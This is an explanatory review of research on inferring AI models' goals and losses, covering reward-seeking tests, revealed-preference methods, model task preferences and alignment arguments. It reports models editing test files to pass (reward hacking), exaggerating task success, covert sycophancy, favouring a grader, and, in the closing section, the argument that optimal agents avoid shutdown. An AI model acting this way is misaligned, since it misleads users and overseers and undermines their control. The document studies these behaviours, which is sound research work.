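Before it read any documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. So the documents changed its behaviour mainly by teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. After that it almost always kept its word, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Neither a fixed habit of breaking promises nor loyalty to the leadership explains this.

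The pattern also appeared with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research rewarded them for passing unit tests. On one measure of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least the reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

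These results call for caution because the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers also had to adjust their method extensively to make it work, so a negative result on a new model might mean only that the documents had not had their intended effect. When they tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party. But it often failed for the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

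### Telling an aim from a habit

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", and argues that many everyday faults of coding models, such as exaggerating how well a task went, are reflexes. If a user says he dislikes this exaggeration, the model will agree but keep doing it. A model that aimed to satisfy him, or even to fool him, would have a reason to stop.

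A co-author of both the metagaming study and the work by Højmark and colleagues objected that models have been shown to adapt to what they believe the grader will reward. The post's author accepts that finding, and it is compatible with the post's position. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not on others. For example, the same model could work out what a grader will reward in a coding test and exaggerate out of habit in conversation.

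Another commenter suggested that the distinction may also be a matter of degree, because more varied training could make reflexes more sensitive to context. If a habit draws on the model's current beliefs about the grader and works in situations unlike those in training, treating it as an aim would lead to nearly the same predictions.

Several observations together could separate the main possibilities. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Idealised versions of four motives should lead to different combinations of results:

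| Motive | Cheating is possible but won't score | New belief about what the grader wants | Honest offer of control over reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task as intended | Doesn't cheat | Behaviour stays the same | Leaves the reward alone |
| Habit that reward produced | May cheat anyway | Behaviour mostly stays the same | Has no trained response |
| Reward on the current task | Doesn't cheat | Follows the new belief | Sets it to the maximum |
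| Long-term influence | Doesn't cheat | Follows the new belief while it expects oversight | Leaves it alone so as to be deployed |

The second test can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to gain influence, and Højmark and colleagues don't claim that it can. The honest offer might distinguish them, but only if the model believes the offer. A model that wants reward could reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently.

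Developers could try to earn a reward-seeking model's trust by keeping their word in other experiments. But if they train models to refuse offers to change their own reward, a reward-seeking model may simply learn that such offers are false. It would then leave its reward alone, just as a model that cared only about the task would.

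## Recovering a loss from a language model's choices

A language model might aim at something other than reward, so an observer can ask more generally whether any stable loss fits the model's choices and, if so, which one. Economists have long had ways to test the first question on shoppers' choices, and since 2023 researchers have applied these tests to language models. The models often score well, but so do some very simple rules, which makes a high score harder to interpret than it seems.

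### Choices that no stable loss can explain

Suppose a language model has $10 to spend on tea and coffee, and an experimenter asks it to shop on two occasions with different prices.

| Occasion | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Basket the model buys | Cost of this basket | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $10 | $8 |

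On each occasion the model could have bought the other basket and still had $2 for more tea or coffee. If more of either always lowers the loss, the choice on occasion 1 implies that the coffee-heavy basket has a strictly lower loss than the tea-heavy one, and the choice on occasion 2 implies the opposite, so no stable loss of this kind explains both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids such reversals and also any longer cycle. Let $x_t$ be the basket bought at prices $p_t$. Buying $x_t$ when $x_s$ cost no more reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$, and these comparisons can link into chains. The axiom requires that whenever a chain leads from $x_t$ down to $x_s$, the basket $x_t$ was not cheaper than $x_s$ at the prices where the model bought $x_s$:

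$$p_s\cdot x_t\;\ge\;p_s\cdot x_s .$$

By Afriat's theorem, a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing utility function (a loss with the sign reversed) makes every choice the best affordable one. To check this, nobody has to search through functions. It is enough to look for a utility $u_t$ for each basket and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

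$$u_s-u_t\;\le\;\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t).$$

For tea and coffee, the two inequalities are $u_2-u_1\le-2\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both λs are positive. With more data, a computer can check whether the inequalities have a solution. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, N choices lead to about N² linear inequalities in 2N unknowns, which is a routine problem.

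The test can rule out choices only because it requires that more is better. Without that condition, a loss of zero for every basket would fit any choices. Other conditions exclude nothing further. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if choices fit any utility function under which every basket has a better one nearby, they also fit one in which extra units never become more valuable as they accumulate. Choices from budgets therefore can't show whether a model has such diminishing returns, and many different utility functions usually fit the same choices.

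### Scores close to perfect

GARP either holds or fails, so researchers usually report how badly the choices violate it, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They multiply every budget by a number e, at most 1, so that $x_t$ counts as preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ cost at most e times what the model spent on $x_t$. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the tea and coffee example, the index is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget.

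An index of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency. Suppose tea and coffee both cost $1, and the model buys 2 tea and 4 coffee for $6 when 4 tea and 2 coffee would also have cost $6. Then tea rises to $2, and the model buys 4 tea and 2 coffee for $10, although the other basket costs only $8. These choices violate GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, the first choice no longer shows a preference for one basket over the other, so the index is still 1. Andrews's first version of the paper, from February 2026, treated an index of 1 as proof of consistency. The August version corrects this and suggests drawing prices at random, which makes exact ties practically impossible.

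Other indices measure how much money an adversary could extract. An adversary who could trade at both sets of prices in the table could buy each basket for $8 at one set and sell it to the model for $10 at the other, gaining $4 in total from the model's $20 of spending. These indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a basket changes only slightly.

The best-known result for language models comes from *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that the average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than for people in comparable experiments. He also warns that the tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, a long cycle never occurs without a direct reversal, so the experiment could not reveal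 the subtler inconsistencies possible with many goods.

A simple program can also get a near-perfect index without ever comparing two baskets. At the prices in the table, a program that spends half of every budget on each good would buy 5 tea and 2.5 coffee, then 2.5 tea and 5 coffee. Its index is exactly 1 at any prices, because splitting the budget evenly maximises the product of the two quantities. If GPT-3.5 had only learned to split its spending roughly evenly, it would have scored about as well as it did.

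Later results are more mixed. Andrews reports that, in Wen (2025), telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the axioms behind expected utility and found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reason at length before answering.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) infer a model's utility for each option on a menu from the scores it assigns to the options' labels, just before it converts those scores into probabilities. Every model they studied preferred more to less, and the models' rankings were highly transitive. But Buchanan and Foster distinguish having coherent economic preferences from being unaffected by features that should make no difference. A model may rank investments sensibly by risk and return and still change its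 answer when someone relabels the menu. The tea-and-coffee test would miss this effect unless the experimenter varied the labels as well as the prices.

### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using such tests both during and after training. A developer would generate budgets automatically, ask the model to divide them, and penalize it according to how far its index falls below 1. Nobody would have to judge which answers are right. The model would be penalized for changing its answer when the same problem is reworded. Andrews would check consistency only within a fixed role, since a model has no reason to make the same choices when playing a pensioner as when playing a gambler.

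A similar penalty applies to beliefs. If a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, an adversary can sell it a bet that pays $1 if it rains for $0.60 and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't for $0.50. The adversary collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. De Finetti's theorem (1937) implies that no such sure profit is possible exactly when the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability. Echenique and Saito (2015) give the corresponding condition for choices under uncertainty, where one set of beliefs and one utility function must explain all the choices. Andrews knows of no test of language models against that condition.

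If training for consistency brought the penalty to zero, some loss would fit all the choices the developer had collected. Andrews stresses that this would not show which loss it is. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have dreadful preferences. It could also bring the penalty to zero by learning to spend half of every budget on each good, whatever its user wanted.

Training a model to be accurate may also make it more consistent. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts contradicted one another less, although they had not rewarded consistency. A loss that is lowest for true beliefs already penalizes some contradictions.

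### Fitting the costs of a diagnosis

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines which loss fits a model's decisions in four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. It tests three models from 2025, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, and runs GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning.

As with the two doctors, a decision alone can't separate a low estimate of the risk from a mild dislike of missing it. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask for the probability that the patient is ill in one query and for a decision in another. The model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If p is the stated probability, the expected losses of these options are

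$$\ell(\text{diagnose})=(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad \ell(\text{rule out})=p\,c_{FN},\qquad \ell(\text{defer})=c_{D}.$$

The three costs are for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. The researchers assume that the model picks better options more often but not always, following the logit formula

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\ell(a')}},$$

and they choose the costs that make the observed decisions most probable.

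Suppose the losses are 1 for a false diagnosis, 3 for a missed illness and 0.4 for deferring, and the model estimates a 30% chance of illness. The expected losses are then 0.7 for diagnosing, 0.9 for ruling out and 0.4 for deferring. Deferring is best, and the formula gives the model a 43% chance of choosing it. If all three losses were ten times as large, that chance would be 95%. The overall size of the fitted losses therefore reflects how reliably the model chooses the best option, and only their ratios show how it weighs one error against another.

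With these costs, the best policy is to rule out illness below a 13% chance, diagnose it above 60% and defer in between. The reverse also holds. Any policy with two such cutoffs, l and h, is exactly optimal for some costs, namely

$$c_{FP}=1,\qquad c_D=1-h,\qquad c_{FN}=\frac{1-h}{l}.$$

So the fit can go wrong only if the model's decisions don't follow cutoffs in its stated probability, for instance if it diagnoses a condition at 40% and rules it out at 60%. Following cutoffs is a weak requirement, but a model can still violate it.

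The match score is the share of cases in which the model's decision was the best choice under a given set of costs and the model's stated probability. The last two columns use costs refitted after a probability was added to the prompt.

| Model | Costs the model reports in general | Costs it reports for the case | Fitted costs, plain prompt | Fitted costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt |
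|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

A model's stated probabilities are only a proxy for whatever it acts on. Yamin and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding random noise to the probabilities and by averaging five answers to the same question, and the fitted cost ratios hardly changed. These checks cover random error but not a steady bias. For example, if a model choosing between diagnosing an illness and ruling it out stated twice the odds it acts on, it would appear to give missed illnesses half the weight it really does.

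### What a constant policy would score

A score of 82% can be weak evidence that a loss guides a model's decisions. A program that answers "defer" to every question, ignoring all information about the patient, is exactly optimal for a loss that assigns zero loss to deferring, and would score 100%. More generally, such a loss matches every case in which a model defers. If a model defers 80% of the time, this loss already matches 80% of its decisions, and a score of 82% closes only about a tenth of the gap between that and a perfect match.

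This is a real concern because several of the models almost always defer in some of the tasks, which drives the fitted cost of deferral toward zero. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this but report neither the deferral rates nor the score of the best constant policy, so readers can't subtract that score from the figures in the table.

On the diabetes task, the choices of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched the loss fitted to them in 98.6% of cases, the highest plain-prompt score of any model on any task. When the researchers added the model's own probability to the prompt, the match fell to 72% on diabetes but rose on the other three tasks. A near-constant policy would explain this, since a loss can easily fit a model's choices if it almost always declines to decide. With the probability in the prompt, the model decided more often, and a loss fitted those decisions less well.

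The scores are more convincing when the prompt includes a probability. The models became more decisive, and GPT-5 with high reasoning made choices consistent with its fitted costs in every case on all four tasks. It evidently based its decisions on cutoffs in the stated probability. But applying a cutoff to a given number is much easier than weighing a patient's symptoms, and the prompt without a probability is closer to how people consult a chatbot.

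The reported costs did far worse than the fitted ones, partly because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match the same decisions they used for scoring. They also asked for a recommendation, namely what the relative costs of the errors "should be" for a decision-support system or a particular patient. A model that recommends one set of costs and acts on another isn't following its own advice, but it may still be able to describe what it does.

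On diabetes, the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched none of its decisions at all. That is less mysterious than it sounds. Deferring is the best option for some probability only if

$$c_D<\frac{c_{FP}\,c_{FN}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}},$$

which is the expected loss at the point where diagnosing and ruling out are equally bad. With error costs of 1 and 5, deferring has to cost less than 0.83. A model that reports a deferral cost of 1 and then defers on nearly every patient will score close to zero, however sensible its view of the two errors is.

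### Whether the fitted loss predicts anything new

A recovered loss is most useful if it predicts what happens when circumstances change. Yamin and colleagues changed the prompt in two ways, either telling the model which costs to use or giving it the true probability of illness. They calculated the loss from the user's costs and the patients' real conditions, and compared how much they predicted it would fall after each change with how much it actually fell.

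| What the prompt supplied | Costs used for the prediction | Correlation with the actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The user's costs | The user's costs | 0.56 |
| The user's costs | Refitted to decisions after the prompt | 0.91 |
| The true probability | Fitted before the prompt | −0.26 |
| The true probability | Refitted to decisions after the prompt | 0.75 |

The two high correlations show only that three costs summarise the decisions well, because they use costs fitted to the new decisions to "predict" the effect of those same decisions. The other two correlations could have been calculated in advance. The correlation of 0.56 is moderately encouraging, since a model's fitted costs gave some idea of how much it would gain from being told better ones.

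The −0.26 is evidence against treating the fitted costs as a stable property of the model. Better information about a patient should change an agent's beliefs but not its costs. Here it changed both, because the models acted as though deferring had a higher cost once a probability appeared in the prompt. Someone who used the loss fitted on plain prompts to predict the benefit of better information would have done slightly worse than someone who ignored the loss.

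Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The fitted ratios usually moved toward the user's ratio, but many fell short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5's ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's did so most often.

### Choosing for somebody else

When a model moves only partway toward a user's preferences, it may be striking the same compromise every time. Or it may follow the user on some occasions and preferences of its own on others. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the second possibility. An assistant chooses from a menu S on a person's behalf. With probability α it chooses as the person would, and otherwise it chooses by its own utility:

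$$\rho_{AI}(x,S)=\alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{U_S}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{V_S} .$$

Here u is the person's utility, v is the assistant's, and $U_S$ and $V_S$ are the sums of u and v over all the options on the menu. Each fraction is the logit formula in another notation, with −log u as the loss. Alignment is the similarity of u and v, and compliance is α. If compliance is perfect, an assistant with hostile preferences behaves exactly like one that shares the person's preferences, and the two differ only when compliance is lower.

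The mixture can be detected from how choices change when an option is removed. Suppose a person picks hotels X, Y and Z in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the assistant's own ratio is 1 to 2 to 3, and α is one half. Offered all three, the assistant books each a third of the time. With Z unavailable, it books X with probability 7/15 and Y with probability 8/15. Under a single utility of this kind, removing Z would not change the ratio of X to Y, so the shift from 1:1 to 7:8 shows that a second utility also affects the choices.

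The size of the shift reveals α. Write S for the full menu and T for the menu without Z, and let

$$\Gamma(\rho,\rho')=\rho(X,S)\,\rho'(Y,T)-\rho(Y,S)\,\rho'(X,T).$$

This is zero when both sets of choices come from the same utility. Suleymanov proves that

$$\alpha=\frac{\Gamma(\rho_{AI},\rho_{AI})}{\Gamma(\rho_{AI},\rho_{H})+\Gamma(\rho_{H},\rho_{AI})},$$

where ρ_H stands for the person's own choices. For the hotels, the numerator is 1/45 and the denominator 2/45, which gives one half. Subtracting the person's share from the assistant's choices then leaves the assistant's own ratio of 1 to 2 to 3.

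Separating an assistant's utility from that of the person it serves requires data on both their choices. With only the assistant's choices, and at least four options, an analyst can usually still recover the two utilities but can't tell which is the person's. The analyst could therefore learn that the two conflict without learning which one the assistant mostly follows. If the assistant's choices match the person's exactly, no amount of data can establish whether the assistant shares the person's preferences or obeys them perfectly.

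Suleymanov's results are purely theoretical, and language models may not satisfy the assumptions. The method attributes every shift of this kind to a hidden utility. But removing an option from a menu also changes the order and labels of the rest, which alone would shift the choices of a model that tends to choose the first option. The theory allows a check, because the formula must give the same α for every pair of options and every pair of menus for which it is defined, and it probably wouldn't for a model that merely favours the first option.

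### Letting models pick their work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers choices between tasks. The models had to start on whatever they picked, because people often say they would choose one thing and then choose another. In one experiment, each model could do a short or a doubled version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. In the other experiments, models chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional assignments to begin.

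Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that needed equally long answers, so a general preference for writing less can't explain the difference. The aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a standard capability index was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among nine that don't, which is weak evidence with so few models.

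For the questions, the researchers gave each one a score s, with the chance of choosing question i over question j equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_i-s_j)/400}} .$$

This is the logit formula again, with the score as a utility. A model's most and least favoured types of question were typically over 600 points apart, enough for the model to choose the favourite 97% of the time. Models tended to choose questions that asked them to explain concepts and avoid those that asked them to recommend products or make ethical judgements. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear, which scored 310 points lower. The researchers call this avoidance covert sycophancy.

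Nearly every model ranked "leisure" questions highest. The researchers built these questions by working backward from what models write when told to write anything they like. A language model helped build them, while people wrote the rest. Since models also preferred well-written questions in general, polished wording may explain some of the preference for leisure questions.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the training objectives don't readily explain them. For example, AI companies earn money from tedious work, so they have no reason to train models to avoid it. This shows that nobody intended the preference, but not where it came from. The researchers had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from learning to predict text. Human writing is full of complaints about dull work, and a model might come to dislike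 such work just by imitating that writing. The researchers also suggest that covert sycophancy may come from training on human feedback, in which case training would explain at least that preference.

The preferences also don't show that a model is bad at minimising its training loss. Training usually gives a model a task and scores how well it does it. If the model rarely gets to choose between tasks, its loss hardly depends on what it would choose, so it could rank tasks in almost any order and still score very well.

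Wang and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Cycles were rarer in the more capable of the 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 for the questions. Some models, however, strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, across 14 models, and only −0.25 for professional assignments, across 13, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures that include every model, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair description of behaviour, but the weaker correlations suggest that some of the improvement comes from capable models choosing less by position, and not from more consistent views about the tasks.

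The number of cycles also depends on how strong a model's preferences are. A model that has no preference among three tasks and chooses at random between each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. More capable models had stronger preferences, so they would have shown fewer cycles even if the less capable models' underlying rankings were just as orderly.

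### Models that fail in a different way each time

The idea that capable models have more coherent preferences comes largely from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak. Larger models gave answers that fitted a utility function better. Andrews considers the strength of this finding contested, citing stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) that still found substantial incoherence. Wang and colleagues object that the models never faced the consequences of their answers. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who found that appealing to models' preferences did not reliably make them work harder.

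Their own experiments partly answer the second criticism, since they found the same trends when models had to do the tasks they chose. The evidence for stronger preferences is firmer than the evidence for fewer cycles. A ranking of tasks is also narrower than a set of values about the world, so the replication supports the trends more than it supports the broad utility functions in *Utility Engineering*.

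Even a model with orderly preferences may not act on them effectively. Everitt and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested pursued a given goal less well than their abilities allowed. An observer who recovered the goal correctly but assumed optimal pursuit would have overestimated how well the models would perform.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches the same problem through repeated attempts at one task. If a model's answers are y and the right answer is t, then the average squared error splits into two parts:

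$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)^2\big]=\underbrace{(\bar y-t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}},$$

where $\bar y$ is the model's average answer. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an error of 9, all of it variance. The steady model behaves as if it were optimal for a loss that is lowest at 13, and an observer who worked this out could predict its next answer. The erratic model misses by just as much, but no single target accounts for where its answers land.

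The paper calls a model incoherent to the extent that its errors come from variance. It reports that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, while the effect of model size differed between experiments. This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found, because a model can be quite consistent about which assignment it picks and still fail differently each time it attempts a long one.

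Variance alone doesn't show whether a model has a goal. A stopped clock never varies, yet it has no goal. The poker program Cepheus varies its play in identical situations because a predictable player loses money. To forecast a model's behavior, we need to know whether the variation lowers the loss, as it does in poker, or raises it. If it raises it, a recovered loss function may still describe what the model does on average, but it will be a poor guide to how any particular attempt fails.

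## Alignment arguments that assume optimality

Trained AI systems miss the optimum of their loss, sometimes by a wide margin, so showing that harm would be optimal isn't enough to show that a system is dangerous. An argument for danger needs a premise weaker than optimality that still supports the same conclusion. Five well-known alignment arguments differ in whether they have one.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

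King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses this story to introduce a model of a robot whose designer lists only some of the things she cares about.

In the model, a state of the world has L attributes, and the designer's utility U rises with every one of them. To represent limited resources, the model treats a state s as feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot has a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the model assumes that the robot increases this proxy toward its highest feasible value.

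If the world settles down, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could trade a little more of it for something on the list. This may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it does:

- For every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. In effect, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
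- At least one unlisted attribute has a low enough minimum.

For any u, utility then ends up below u if the minimum is low enough. The first condition fails if, for instance, U is the sum of two attributes and the constraint limits the same sum. A robot could then keep raising one attribute and lowering the other by the same amount without changing U.

The theorem assumes that the robot is optimal for its training loss among all feasible states of the world. The robot's internal workings don't matter. However, the proof shows that the robot doesn't have to reach the optimum. Let P* be the highest proxy utility in any feasible state where the designer's utility is at least u. Any feasible state with a higher proxy utility must have a designer's utility below u. The second condition guarantees that such states exist, so the robot only has to exceed P*.

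The protection a shortfall gives depends on how far P* is below the maximum. In the paper's example, a system that ranks posts affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and proxy utility is the sum of the first two. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. If they add up to exactly 100 and no attribute can fall below zero, then true utility is at most $P+\sqrt{200-P^2}$, where P is the proxy utility.

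| Proxy utility | Share of its maximum | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42% | 18.8 |
| 10.0 | 71% | 20.0 |
| 12.8 | 91% | 18.8 |
| 14.0 | 99% | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 100% | 14.1 |

A system that starts at 6.0 helps users at first and leaves them worse off than before only after it passes 91% of the maximum, so one that stalls at 85% does no harm.

A robot that maximises Midas's gold imperfectly can still leave him much worse off. Let g and f be the changes in his gold and food from today, with g + f ≤ 0, and let his utility be $-e^{-g}-e^{-f}$, which is −2 today. If his food can fall by 10 units, a robot that fully maximises gold lowers his utility to about −22,000. A robot that gets only half the possible gold still lowers it to about −148.

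Poor optimisation can weaken the threat from a robot, but it can also do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that destroys large amounts of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. The designer's safest choice is to switch such a robot off immediately. One remedy they propose, updating the proxy before the robot has changed the world much, works only if the robot doesn't waste resources.

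Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by measuring how much information a safe objective has to contain. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy that exactly maximises a proxy reward $\hat r$, which depends only on outcomes. To keep the value for the designer above a safety threshold V†, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward r*:

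$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average value of optimising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with the given chances of heads. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

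With V† at 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a manageable amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures because they think safe outcomes are so rare that specifying a single one might take terabytes, but this estimate is not part of the proof. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though a second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes.

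The catastrophe in this model depends on exact maximisation. Another of their theorems adds a penalty for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than the uninformed policies. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that limited optimisation can be useful, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right limit or establish what happens to an agent that is 99% of the way to the maximum.

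### Choices that nobody can exploit

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will look like maximisers of expected utility. His example is a traveller who would rather be in San Jose than San Francisco, in Berkeley than San Jose, and in San Francisco than Berkeley. She pays $50 for each trip and returns to San Francisco $150 poorer. He argued that sufficiently optimised agents won't make such choices, and that this is why they will look like expected utility maximisers.

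The argument draws on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness) and have no cycles in its ranking (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both options must not change its preference (independence), and no outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). People have inferred from this that a capable AI will have goals it steers the world toward, and that it will protect those goals.

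Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* objects to this last step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains his point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. For example, the traveller may enjoy round trips. Explaining behaviour this way uses the trivial loss again, so the argument requires that the agent be optimal for some loss in a restricted class.

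Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Restricting what the agent can care about would connect the two. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers agents that care only about the state of the world at some final time.

Suppose an agent starts in one of ten rooms and walks to either the kitchen or the garden, where the episode ends. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strategies. If it cares only about where it ends up and prefers one destination to the other, only two strategies can be optimal, namely always going to the kitchen and always going to the garden. Another 20 strategies differ from one of these in a single room. Even if we allow one such lapse, the restriction to optimal strategies excludes all but 22, so the argument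 still works well for agents that are only nearly optimal.

But the argument depends on this restriction, which excludes agents that people might want to build. An agent that follows the directions on a sign in its starting room will usually visit the kitchen from some rooms and the garden from others. The agent is predictable and obedient, but no preference between the kitchen and the garden explains its behavior.

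Another way to restrict the class is to count only differences that a training process could respond to. Training wouldn't select for twitching in one particular random pattern, so a utility function that rewards that pattern wouldn't count. The argument then depends on what training includes. If nobody in training offers the traveller a round trip, nothing removes her willingness to pay for one. Even an offer on one day in 10,000 would lose her only 1.5 cents a day on average, so training for profit would hardly affect that willingness.

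*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes the more modest claim in its title. An agent can be subject to such a force and still be far from optimal. To predict anything from the claim, we would need to know how strong the force is compared with everything else that shapes the agent.

Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he defines a coherence theorem as one showing that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility, and he says no such theorem exists. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is sometimes better and never worse.

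The completeness axiom causes the most trouble. Consider an agent that can't rank a career in medicine against one in music. It prefers medicine with a $1,000 bonus to medicine without one, but it can't rank the bonus version against music either. No utility function can represent these preferences, because treating the gaps in the ranking as ties would give music the same utility as both versions of medicine, which have different utilities. Someone could exploit the agent by getting it to swap medicine with the bonus for music, and then music for medicine without the bonus. The agent can avoid this, while its preferences remain incomplete, by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

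Some readers replied that Thornley's definition is too narrow, since the theorems that writers on AI cite are real and link particular kinds of sensible behaviour to particular kinds of consistency. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it doesn't justify inferring that an agent maximises expected utility because nobody can exploit it. That inference also needs a reason for the agent to have complete preferences.

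*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) separates the question of whether AI systems will maximise expected utility from whether they should. It criticises expected utility theory as a complete theory of rationality because the theory has no account of how an agent should reason about its preferences. The theory identifies the best action for a given utility function, but doesn't address whether the agent has good reason to value those outcomes. This matters for proposals to train models to be consistent. An assistant that says it can't rank two treatments for a patient violates completeness, and a penalty for this would push it to invent a ranking even when the honest answer is that the choice depends on what the patient values.

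### Keeping options open

The argument that AI systems will seek power starts from the observation that an agent can do more with resources and freedom of action than without them, whatever it wants. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) formalizes this observation in theorems about optimal strategies.

The core reasoning is a counting argument. Suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to the four outcomes in every possible order, shutting down is optimal in a quarter of the arrangements and staying on is optimal in three quarters. So staying on is optimal in most arrangements, whichever four rewards we use.

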